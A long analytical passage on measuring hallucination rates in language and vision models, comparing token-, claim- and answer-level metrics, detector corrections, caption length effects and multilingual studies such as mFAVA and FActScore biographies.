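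Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely more on their own earlier text and less on the source as a summary goes on. In Llama, the last sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention weight as the first or middle one, while in Mistral the weight was spread evenly. A comparison of two models can't establish the cause. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by having Llama summarise the document in pieces and then merge the results, which cut the gap between the last part and the average of the first four from 10.3 points to 2.0.

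Other studies compare long and short answers to different questions. This is weaker evidence, because difficult questions may cause both longer answers and more errors. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), incorrect text answers tended to be longer, and length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. *HalluCXR* (2026) found the same for answers about chest X-rays, where length had an AUROC of 0.78. But on narrowly targeted questions about the X-rays, where all the answers were short, length detected errors no better than chance.

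### Lower scores from saying less

A model can improve its caption-level score by mentioning only the one or two objects it is surest of. This also improves its object-level score if the objects it leaves out are the less reliable ones from the end of a long caption. Neither score penalises a caption for omitting most of the picture.

Sandhu and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method for reducing hallucinations. They retrained a small part of LLaVA-1.5-7B and made the model less likely to name an object when that part drew little on the image. At the 128-token limit, the caption-level score fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, but the captions averaged 43.7 words, about half the original length. In their main test, object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention, fell from 78% to 70%.

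They acknowledge that giving both models the same token limit doesn't make their captions the same length. Their results allow a closer match, because the original model's captions averaged 49.5 words at the 64-token limit. Its caption-level score at that limit was 28.0%, which reduces the method's advantage from 30 points to 6.5. If the method's captions were also 49.5 words long and had the same error rate per word as before, the gap would be about 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. The method's score also fell slightly, from 23.0% to 21.5%, when the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens. This can't happen if the longer captions just continue the shorter ones, so something else may have differed between those runs.

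The same length correction can change a ranking. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) compares its training method with another, EOS, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. EOS has the lower caption-level score, 41.0% against 42.4%, but its captions average 83 words instead of 98. At 98 words and the same error rate per word, EOS would score about 46%. EOS also has lower object recall, 75.0% against 76.5%.

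*Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) rejects some of its best scores because they come with short captions, which it treats as a sign of lost content. One setting of its method scored 23.5% at the caption level and 7.7% at the object level, with captions of 68 words. The paper instead recommends a setting that scored worse, at 32.6% and 9.4%, but produced captions of 82 words.

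The most convincing results keep length and coverage steady. Zheng and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's caption-level score from 52.2% to 41.6% with a method that penalises objects the model is likely to invent. Caption length went from 100.8 to 100.0 words and recall from 80.3% to 80.1%, so shorter or less complete captions can't explain the improvement. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) instead plots the hallucination rate against response length. A version of LLaVA-NeXT trained with its method hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%, with comparable coverage.

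Matching lengths across languages is harder, because the same number of tokens or characters can hold more content in one language than in another. Asking for the same number of facts, or measuring how many of the relevant facts each answer includes, would be fairer than cutting all answers after the same number of tokens. Cutting also removes later text, where the languages may differ most.

Coverage also helps explain why the two scores can rank a newer model differently against an older one. On AMBER, another image-description benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that the newer Qwen2-VL had a lower object-level score than LLaVA-1.5 (6.6% against 11.2%) but a slightly higher caption-level score (50.3% against 47.9%). Qwen2-VL covered 71.8% of the objects in the images, while LLaVA-1.5 covered only 50.2%. Each object Qwen2-VL mentioned was more likely to be correct, but it mentioned more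 objects, which gave each caption more chances to include an error. Which model is preferable depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research on visually impaired people who use automatic captions, in which some valued completeness more and others valued correctness more.

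## Token-level rates in thirty languages: the mFAVA study

The caption experiments changed only the length of the answers, but between languages the model's knowledge and the detector's accuracy change too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tried to allow for the detector's errors when they estimated token-level hallucination rates for 11 models in 30 languages. They found no relation between a language's rate and the amount of text it has online, whereas Thoresen and Smart found that rates rise steeply from English to Icelandic.

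### A detector trained on translations

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues started from FAVA, an English collection of about 30,000 passages in which a language model had inserted six types of error, including wrong names, invented events and unverifiable claims. They machine-translated the passages into 30 languages and used them to train detectors based on Meta's Llama-3-8B. In each of the five languages with human labels for comparison, a single detector trained on all the languages did better than one trained on that language alone.

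The researchers then built a multilingual test set, mFAVA. In each language, GPT-4 answered each of 300 questions in three to five sentences, then planted errors in its answers and labeled the errors. These labels cost about $77 per language. Human labels cost about $900, so only five languages have them. The table gives the detector's token-level F1 against both kinds of labels.

| Language | F1, GPT-4 labels | F1, human labels |
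|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 |

The detector was trained on errors that a language model inserted, so it finds GPT-4's inserted errors more easily than the spans that people consider wrong. On GPT-4's labels, its F1 ranged from 44 in Hebrew to 91 in Portuguese.

Even the human labels aren't fully independent of GPT-4. To join the study, annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 on ten trial passages. All five annotators for a language marked the same 50 passages, and for these the researchers kept the marks of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. The annotators thought 47% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader. If models' own mistakes are subtler, the detector misses a larger share of them than of the errors in its test set.

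### From flagged tokens to a corrected rate

For the main experiment, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used GPT-4 to write one or two questions about the opening section of each of 25,685 Wikipedia articles, for a total of 51,133 questions. They put these to 11 open models from six families (Llama, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), each with at most 9 billion parameters. The models answered without access to the articles, and the detector compared their answers with the Wikipedia text.

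Let H be the number of flagged tokens and N the number of all generated tokens in a language. P and R are the detector's token-level precision and recall in that language. The corrected rate is

(P × H) / (R × N)

Suppose the detector flags 12,000 of 100,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Then 60% of the flagged tokens, or 7,200, are hallucinated. These are 75% of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 7,200 / 0.75 = 9,600, a rate of 9.6%.

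The correction multiplies the flagged share by precision divided by recall (P / R), here 0.8. All 11 models have the same multiplier in a given language, so the correction affects comparisons between languages but not the order of the models within one. Using one multiplier for every model assumes that the detector makes the same kinds of errors on all of them, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. In mFAVA, precision and recall are measured on text by GPT-4, which isn't one of the 11 models.

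### Precision depends on how common errors are

A detector doesn't have one fixed precision. If T is the true share of hallucinated tokens and f the false positive rate, then

P = R × T / (R × T + f × (1 − T))

This is the standard formula for how far to trust a positive medical test, as given in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. When errors are rare, the detector has few hallucinated tokens to find and many correct ones to flag by mistake, so its precision falls. Human annotators marked almost four spans per passage in mFAVA, and the passages are only a few sentences long. Ordinary answers probably contain far fewer errors, so the detector's precision on them should be lower than in the test, and the corrected rate would be too high.

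Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on T in this way. The alternative is therefore to correct the rate with these two:

T = (flagged share − f) / (R − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. With a recall of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%, the estimate falls to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, partly because the false positive rate comes from only 32 uninfected people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and adds confidence intervals that account for this uncertainty.

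The two corrections can give very different results. In the table, the detector always has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75 on the test passages and flags 12% of the tokens in the real answers. Only the share of hallucinated tokens in the test passages changes.

| Hallucinated share of test passages | False positive rate | Rate using P / R | Rate using the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
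| 15% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 9.6% | −0.8% |

The corrections agree only when errors are as common in the test passages as in the real answers. In the last row, the alternative correction gives an impossible negative rate because the detector flags a smaller share of the real answers than of the correct text in the test passages. That can happen only if its false positive rate was lower on the real answers than in the test.

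Something similar probably happens in mFAVA. On the human-labelled German passages, the detector had a precision of 58% and a recall of 74%. The published estimates imply that it flagged about 11% of the tokens in the German answers of one model, Aya. The alternative correction would give Aya a negative rate if more than about 17% of the tokens in the test passages were hallucinated. The share may well be higher, since the short German passages contain almost six marked spans each. A likely reason for a negative rate is that the detector often flags correct words next to an error, and the test passages are full of errors. Edwards and colleagues stress that recall and the false positive rate must be the same on the new data as on the test data. Checking this for mFAVA would require people to label a sample of the 11 models' own answers in each language.

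### Do GPT-4's labels give the same rates as human labels?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated the hallucination rates of three models in the five human-labelled languages twice, once with the human labels and once with GPT-4's. The 15 pairs of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, which they take as justification for using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages.

The check is weaker than it looks, because both estimates in a pair start from the same flagged tokens. A model with many flagged tokens gets a high estimate either way, so the two sets would correlate even if GPT-4's labels poorly reflected the detector's accuracy. Only the multiplier P / R differs, and there are only five pairs of multipliers to compare.

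| Language | P / R, GPT-4 labels | P / R, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 |

Switching from GPT-4's labels to human ones lowers the German rates by a quarter and raises the Turkish rates by about a ninth. This reverses the order of the two languages for Aya, which hallucinates more in German than in Turkish according to GPT-4's labels (11.5% against 10.6%) but less according to human labels (8.7% against 11.9%). Differences of a few points between languages therefore mean little when the estimates come from GPT-4's labels alone.

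### Why token-level scores can't correct an answer-level rate

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report no answer-level rate, and their detector's precision and recall couldn't be used to correct one. These scores measure how many tokens the detector gets wrong, but the answer-level rate depends on which answers contain those tokens.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers of 100 tokens each. Ten of the answers contain 20 hallucinated tokens each, so the true token-level rate is 2% and the true answer-level rate is 10%. Two detectors each flag 150 tokens, 100 of them correctly, so both have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.5.

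| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 10 in each of the ten faulty answers | 20 in each of five faulty answers |
| False flags | 5 in each of the ten faulty answers | 1 in each of 50 clean answers |
| Token-level rate, corrected | 2% | 2% |
| Answer-level rate, reported | 10% | 55% |
| Answer-level rate × P / R | 13% | 73% |

The correction recovers the true token-level rate for both detectors. But applying it to the answer-level rate introduces an error for Detector 1, whose uncorrected rate was accurate, and increases the existing error for Detector 2.

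Veterinary surveys have the same problem when they count a herd as infected if any animal tests positive. In *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*, a survey in Cameroon, testing ten animals per herd for brucellosis would detect 84% of infected herds if 15% of their animals had antibodies, and 91% if 20% did. But testing more animals also makes vets more likely to wrongly classify a healthy herd as infected, just as checking more tokens makes it more likely that an answer without hallucinations is wrongly flagged.

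*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge that checks a food-ordering agent. The judge's recall was known only for types of defect, but the rate to be corrected counted individual turns of conversation. A reported rate of 10% implied a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed false positive rate, and this range is only a rough guide because the recall and the reported rate were measured at different levels.

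The alternative formula works for answers if recall and the false positive rate are both measured on whole answers. With the 78% recall and 11% false positive rate estimated earlier for LettuceDetect, it corrects a reported answer-level rate of 30% to 28%, and one of 15% to 6%. The false positive rate can't be measured on the mFAVA passages, because GPT-4 inserted errors throughout the set and left few, if any, error-free answers. Any error-free answers used instead would also need to match the usual answer length in each language.

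### Rates and answer lengths in 30 languages

The models' corrected token-level rates, averaged over the languages, ranged from about 7% to 12%. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 had the highest. Smaller models generally hallucinated more. Models that officially support more languages also hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88, but the reported p-value of 0.049 implies that this correlation rests on only five data points.

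Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's rate and either its share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, or the number of articles in its Wikipedia.

The gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes mostly from the correction. On GPT-4's labels, the detector's recall in Hebrew is 33%, so the correction multiplies the Hebrew rate by 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Dividing the corrected rates by these multipliers shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. The corrected Hebrew rate is almost three times the Sindhi rate, but the flagged share is only about a third higher. If recall on real Hebrew answers were 60% and precision stayed the same, the corrected Hebrew rate would be about 9%. Neither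 language has human labels to check the detector's recall.

The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handle better, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. Answer length and the token-level rate showed almost no correlation across languages (r = −0.05). With 30 languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.32, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

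Which language gets longer answers can depend on whether length is counted in words or tokens. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put the same 68 questions to five models in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian answers were 20% shorter in words (345 against 428) but 31% longer in tokens (804 against 614). When the models had to answer an English question in Norwegian, they wrote only 204 words on average. Some answers, mostly Norwegian ones, stopped in mid-sentence, and most of the models had a limit of 1,000 tokens. The mFAVA models had a similar limit of 1,024 tokens, which leaves less room for content in languages that need more tokens per word.

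Answer length also varies among languages with plenty of text online. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude answered 12 sets of equivalent prompts in six languages. Its answers averaged 266 words in French, 213 in English and 205 in German. An answer-level comparison would therefore put French at a disadvantage.

An invented example shows how much this could matter in mFAVA. The token-level rate is 8% in both languages and each hallucinated span is 20 tokens long, but answers are three times as long in the high-resource language. If spans fall at random and an answer has m of them on average, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

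| Illustration | High-resource language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 300 | 100 |
| Token-level rate | 8% | 8% |
| Hallucinated spans per answer | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Answer-level rate, spans at random | 70% | 33% |
| Answer-level rate, all spans in answers to half the questions | 45% | 28% |

The high-resource language has twice the answer-level hallucination rate, though the same share of its text is wrong. The last row keeps the same number of errors but confines them to half the questions, which narrows the gap without closing it. Someone using these models in the high-resource language would get more answers with errors, but also three times as much text.

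### Do models hallucinate more in low-resource languages?

Thoresen and Smart report a disadvantage for low-resource languages, as do *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) and the earlier work on factual accuracy that *Better To Ask in English?* (2025) reviews. The lack of such a trend in mFAVA therefore needs explaining.

One reason may be the choice of languages. German is the only language in both studies, since mFAVA has no English, Danish or Icelandic. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also left out languages that GPT-4 wrote badly, including Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil. Models probably hallucinate a lot in these languages, so leaving them out could hide a trend. Thoresen and Smart's trend could also be a coincidence. If resources had no effect, their four languages would still fall into the expected order one time in 24. All five of their models produced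 that order, but the same detectors judged them all, so the five results aren't independent.

Researchers also disagree about which languages are low-resource. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) counts Mandarin as low-resource, while mFAVA treats Chinese as high-resource. This disagreement doesn't affect mFAVA's finding of no correlation, which is based on counts of web pages and articles rather than on high- or low-resource labels.

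The difference in task seems at first to predict the opposite of these results. Thoresen and Smart's models were given the article, while the mFAVA models had to rely on memory, which should be less reliable for languages with little training text. Consistent with this, average accuracy on Datta and colleagues' questions about capital cities was 17% lower in German than in English, 58% lower in Hindi and 66% lower in Urdu. mFAVA includes both Hindi and Urdu, so this evidence suggests that it should show a clear trend.

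A question about a capital city requires one specific fact, but a long answer can stay general instead of giving details the model might get wrong, and vague text lowers the token-level rate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues didn't measure how many facts the answers covered. They read 60 of Aya's German and Arabic answers and found that 10% contained repeated words or sentences and 5% contained "I don't know". The questions also came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi ones may have been easier. The detector can check an answer only against the Wikipedia text it receives, so it may flag a correct detail that the text leaves out. Longer answers in high-resource languages probably contain more such details.

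Answer length could also hide a trend in the token-level rate, if accuracy falls with length as it did in Zhao and colleagues' biographies. If a model has learned less in a low-resource language but also writes shorter answers in it, those answers may contain only the facts it is most likely to get right. The two effects would then partly cancel out, and the rate would not correlate much with either length or resources. This can't happen to the same extent in Thoresen and Smart's benchmark, where answers are short in every language.

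Detector errors affect the two studies differently. In mFAVA, uncertain multipliers add noise to the comparison between languages, which weakens correlations. Thoresen and Smart didn't correct their rates, and for their larger models, the false positives they warn about could explain most of the gap between Icelandic and English.

False positives can't explain the result for Qwen3-0.6B. Suppose all of Cogito-Llama-70B's Icelandic flags are false, so the detector wrongly flags 15% of correct tokens, and that it does so at the same rate for Qwen3-0.6B. The alternative formula still gives Qwen3-0.6B a true rate of at least (36 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 25%, compared with a reported 3% in English. The English rate could be that high only if the English detector missed almost nine in ten hallucinated tokens. The small model's poor performance in Icelandic is therefore probably real, and it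 is stronger evidence about low-resource languages than the missing correlation in mFAVA, although it comes from one model in one language.

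## False claims and responses with an error: OpenAI's reports and biographies in 19 languages

A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, such as "the bridge opened in 2019". The claim-level rate is the share of the answers' factual claims that are false. It avoids the problems of counting tokens or characters across languages, but it can still rank models differently from the answer-level rate. OpenAI has published both rates for several of its models, and in one pair, the model with the higher claim-level rate has the lower answer-level rate.

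### From an answer to a list of claims

Many claim-level studies follow FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Chataigner and colleagues describe how it scores an answer:

1. A language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each give one piece of information.
2. A program retrieves the relevant passage for each fact from a reference such as Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the fact is true or false given that passage.
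3. The score is the share of the answer's facts that the model judged true.

Averaging these scores over the answers gives the claim version of the per-answer token share S, and pooling all the claims gives the claim version of T.

The claim-level rate depends on how finely the model splits the text. "The bridge opened in June 2019" could be one claim or two, one about the year and one about the month. If only the month is wrong, the sentence's claim-level rate is 100% when it counts as one claim and 50% when it counts as two. The answer-level rate is the same either way.

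### o3 and GPT-4o swap places

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested four models with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, extracted the claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. In the table, the first three columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the last two are calculated from them.

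| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.01 |

For o3, 87.3% of claims are correct, so 7.7 correct claims imply 7.7 / 0.873 = 8.8 claims in total, of which 1.12 are false. This assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims across responses. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published four months later, suggests that it did, since it refers to "the percentage of claims across responses".

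A slightly smaller share of o3's claims are false than GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its responses contain an error (22.0% against 20.6%). This is because o3 makes 13% more claims per response, so each response has more chances to include a false one. It also makes more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8).

The extra claims are enough to explain the reversal. If errors occur independently across claims, the response figures imply that 2.8% of o3's claims and 2.9% of GPT-4o's contain a major error. With only 7.8 claims per response, o3 would make a major error in 19.7% of responses, below GPT-4o's 20.6%.

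Both gaps could be due to chance unless the test was very large. In an unpaired comparison, the 1.4-point gap in responses with an error would be significant only with about 6,600 responses per model. The 0.2-point gap in false claims would require about 26,000 claims per model, even if errors in the same response were independent.

### Minor and major errors

The two rates also use different severity thresholds. A minor error is enough to make a claim false, but a response counts as faulty only if it contains a major error. The identity T = A × L × d holds for claims as well as tokens, but only if both rates use the same threshold.

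For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures are almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. However, 100 of its responses contain about 34 false claims, so as many as 34% of responses could have an error of some kind. The share would be 29% if errors were independent. The two figures therefore don't show that 95% of its responses are free of errors.

A difference in error severity can reverse the ranking of two models even if they make the same number of claims. In an invented example, models P and Q each give 100 responses of ten claims, and no two major errors fall in the same response.

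| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Major errors among them | 10 | 20 |
| Claim-level rate | 10% | 8% |
| Responses with a major error | 10% | 20% |

If errors are independent, an estimated 22% of o3's false claims are major, close to GPT-4o's 23%. The estimate for gpt-5-thinking is only 14%, so its remaining errors may be milder.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking with o3 fits that estimate. The share of claims that are false is 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking, while 78% fewer of its responses have a major error. Part of this difference arises because gpt-5-thinking makes fewer claims, so it makes 70% fewer false claims per response. The rest arises because either major errors fell more than minor ones or the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer responses.

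Making fewer claims matters more for gpt-5-main. Its rate of false claims is 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and it gives 44% fewer responses with a major error. That 44% would be about 33% if it made as many claims as GPT-4o at its own rate of major errors, so some of its advantage comes from giving the reader less information.

All these figures depend on the grading model. People who judged the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI found that, in the disagreements, the grader tended to be right about errors that people had missed. Still, the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sampled claims were false. If 13% were, a grader that called every claim correct would be right 87% of the time. The check also didn't test whether the grader rated errors correctly as minor or major, so it provides less support for the response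 figures.

The gap between models also depends on the prompts. OpenAI also used questions from FActScore and LongFact, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. It had o3 list the claims relevant to each question, then check them in batches of ten with a browser and mark each as true, false or unsure. On these questions o3 made more than five times as many factual errors as gpt-5-thinking, but on the ChatGPT prompts its claim-level rate was 2.8 times as high.

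### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI reported the same pair of rates for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the system card:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The response figures are close to those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), which reports errors in 8.8% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers and 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's when the models could search the web. Without search, the figures were 12.7% and 12.0%, a much smaller improvement.

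Between the two reports, the claim-level rate for GPT-5 Thinking (called gpt-5-thinking in August) fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the prompts or the grading is a more likely cause than an update to the model, which would normally move both rates in the same direction. If the share of false claims that were major had stayed at 14%, the new figures would require almost 50 claims per response, compared with 7.5 in August. The new grader may have split responses into more claims, or judged more errors to be major. Either way, the fall from 4.5% in August to GPT-5.2's 0.8% can't be read as progress between models.

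Comparisons within a single test are safer. The next table shows how much each rate fell from an older model to a newer one. For GPT-5.4 and later models, a response counts as faulty if it contains any factual error, even a minor one.

| Newer and older model | Prompts | Fall in false claims | Fall in faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main, GPT-4o | Typical | 26% | 44% |
| gpt-5-thinking, o3 | Typical | 65% | 78% |
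| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Flagged by users | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Flagged by users | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Instant | Medical, legal and financial | About 60% | 68% |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and were measured on prompts where users had reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's claims as "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, this would mean that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, because a share above 81% can't rise by 23% without exceeding 100%. That is possible on such difficult prompts, but OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, the kind of comparison it made in its GPT-5.4 announcement.

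To see what unequal gains imply, let k be the number of claims per response, c the share of claims that are false, and g the average number of false claims in a faulty response. There are k × c false claims per response, and each faulty response accounts for g of them, so

A = k × c / g

For GPT-5.4, c is 0.67 times its earlier value and A is 0.82 times its earlier value, so k / g must have risen by 22%. The model may now make 22% more claims. Or it may make the same number, but many of the errors it no longer makes were in responses that still contain another error. For example, suppose 100 responses used to contain 60 false claims, spread over 40 of the responses, and now contain 40, spread over 33. The number of false claims has fallen by a third, but only seven more responses are free of errors.

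This second pattern can occur without any change in the kind of errors a model makes. If errors are independent and the number of claims stays the same, a 33% fall in false claims produces an 18% fall in faulty responses when about 79% of the older model's responses were faulty. A rate that high is plausible on prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

OpenAI attributes the difference for GPT-5.5 to a larger number of claims per response. If g stayed the same, this would require about 26% more claims than GPT-5.4 makes. The new model offers almost no benefit to someone who needs a response with no errors, but it gives a reader who checks each claim more correct claims with about the same number of false ones.

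A claim-level gain alone therefore gives little idea of how many more responses are free of errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts (The Verge, 2026). Responses with an error could have fallen by much less than that, or by more, depending on how many claims each model makes.

Both rates fell in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates fell by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* gives the 68% fall in faulty responses. Shorter answers may have contributed to the drop in faulty responses. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, though they were 4% longer on a version for clinicians.

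None of these comparisons breaks down results by language. OpenAI did test GPT-5.2 Thinking in 14 languages, but with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Its accuracy ranged from 80.8% in Yoruba to 91.3% in Spanish. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how many claims the model would make in a free-form answer in Yoruba, or how many of them would be false.

### Biographies in 19 languages

Chataigner and colleagues applied FActScore to free-form answers in 19 languages. They asked six open models, two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23, for biographies of 485 well-known people who have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages. Using the same people in every language avoids the problem of unmatched questions in MultiWikiQHalluA and mFAVA. But many of these people are American, and the models' training data probably contains more about Americans in English than in Tamil, so the choice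 of people may favour English.

They describe their subject as differences in "the frequency of hallucinated answers", which sounds like an answer-level rate, but they measured the average share of facts that Wikipedia supports. They used Mistral-7B, a model outside the three families they tested, to extract and check the facts.

They ran the test in three ways. The first used English prompts that asked for a biography in the target language, and the second used prompts written in the target language. In both, GPT-4 translated the biographies into English and Mistral-7B checked them against English Wikipedia. In the third, they again used prompts in the target language but checked the untranslated biographies against that language's Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of supported facts, with languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl.

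| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Persian and Hindi | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

In all three tests, the share of supported facts is lower for languages with fewer resources. Chataigner and colleagues compared the checking model, Mistral-7B, with human judgements on English biographies and found that its average scores were 9 to 11 points off. That error is larger than the gap between English and the high-resource languages in the first two columns, but much smaller than the 17 to 26 points between English and the low-resource languages. The larger gap is therefore unlikely to come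 from the checking model alone, unless it makes very different mistakes on text translated from those languages.

Larger models did better within each family, and Qwen2-72B did best overall. Biographies were also better supported when the prompt was in English than when it was in the biography's own language, by more than nine points for the low-resource languages.

### What the reference leaves out

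As in mFAVA, an unsupported fact may be correct but missing from the Wikipedia text. English Wikipedia has about 6.8 million pages, compared with 162,000 in Hindi and 80,000 in Swahili. All 485 people have a page in each language, so every biography has a reference, but the page in a smaller Wikipedia may cover less of the person's life.

The second and third columns of the table use biographies written from the same prompts, so they show how much the reference and the checking affect the score. Switching from English Wikipedia to the language's own Wikipedia lowers the score by 13.5 points for medium-resource languages but only 1.5 for English. The gap between English and medium-resource languages grows from 10.5 to 22.5 points, even though the models' knowledge hasn't changed.

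Besides thinner pages, the checking model may be part of the reason. In the third test, Mistral-7B had to work in languages other than English, and it often translated the facts into English without being told to. Japanese and Chinese did much worse in this test than in the other two, despite their large Wikipedias, which suggests that the model struggled with those languages. Chataigner and colleagues consider the second test the most suitable. It used prompts in the language itself and English Wikipedia as the reference.

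English Wikipedia isn't a perfect reference either. Its text usually scored between 90% and 100% when checked against itself, so some correct facts failed the check. Translated Wikipedia text from other languages scored much lower. These pages may contradict the English ones or contain facts that the English ones lack. A model that learned about a person from Turkish text could lose points for the same reason.

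The English results also show how unstable the number of claims can be. The second and third tests should be almost identical for English, since both use English prompts and an English reference, but Mistral-7B found an average of 82 facts per biography in one and 103 in the other. The share of supported facts differed by only 1.5 points, so the claim-level rate is much less sensitive to this instability than a count of false claims would be.

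### Short and missing answers

A biography with one correct fact would normally score 100%, higher than one with 99 correct facts out of 100. To prevent this, Chataigner and colleagues multiplied the score of any biography with fewer than ten facts by a penalty that gets harsher as the number falls. A single correct fact then scores about 0.01%. But if a model writes very short biographies in Tamil, its Tamil score will fall even if every fact is right.

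They treated failed answers in the opposite way, removing biographies that were in the wrong language or had too few distinct words before scoring. The word filter would also remove a brief refusal. Between 71% and 95% of biographies passed, depending on the model and the prompt. For Javanese and Malay, the models rarely answered in the right language. A biography written in English instead of Javanese therefore had no effect on the Javanese average, although one written in Javanese with only one correct fact could lower it.

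This selection could make the gap between languages look too small, because the remaining answers probably come from the models that write the language best and concern the people those models have learned most about. It may also explain some of the English prompts' higher scores, since those prompts generally produced fewer answers in the right language and may have lost more of the weak ones. For Malay, an automatic language check may also have rejected good answers, since Malay and Indonesian are very similar.

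### Fewer true facts, not more false ones

The biographies were also shorter in languages with fewer resources. For the second test, multiplying the number of facts by the unsupported share gives a count of unsupported facts per biography. This count is rough because the scores are averages over biographies and include the penalty.

| Languages | Facts per biography | Unsupported share | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
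|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 28.2% | 59 | 23 |
| High-resource | 73 | 30.7% | 51 | 22 |
| Medium-resource | 59 | 38.7% | 36 | 23 |
| Low-resource | 34 | 52.4% | 16 | 18 |

The unsupported share of facts almost doubles from English to the low-resource languages, but the number of unsupported facts per biography falls slightly. This claim-level rate rises mainly because biographies in the low-resource languages contain only about a quarter as many supported facts as those in English.

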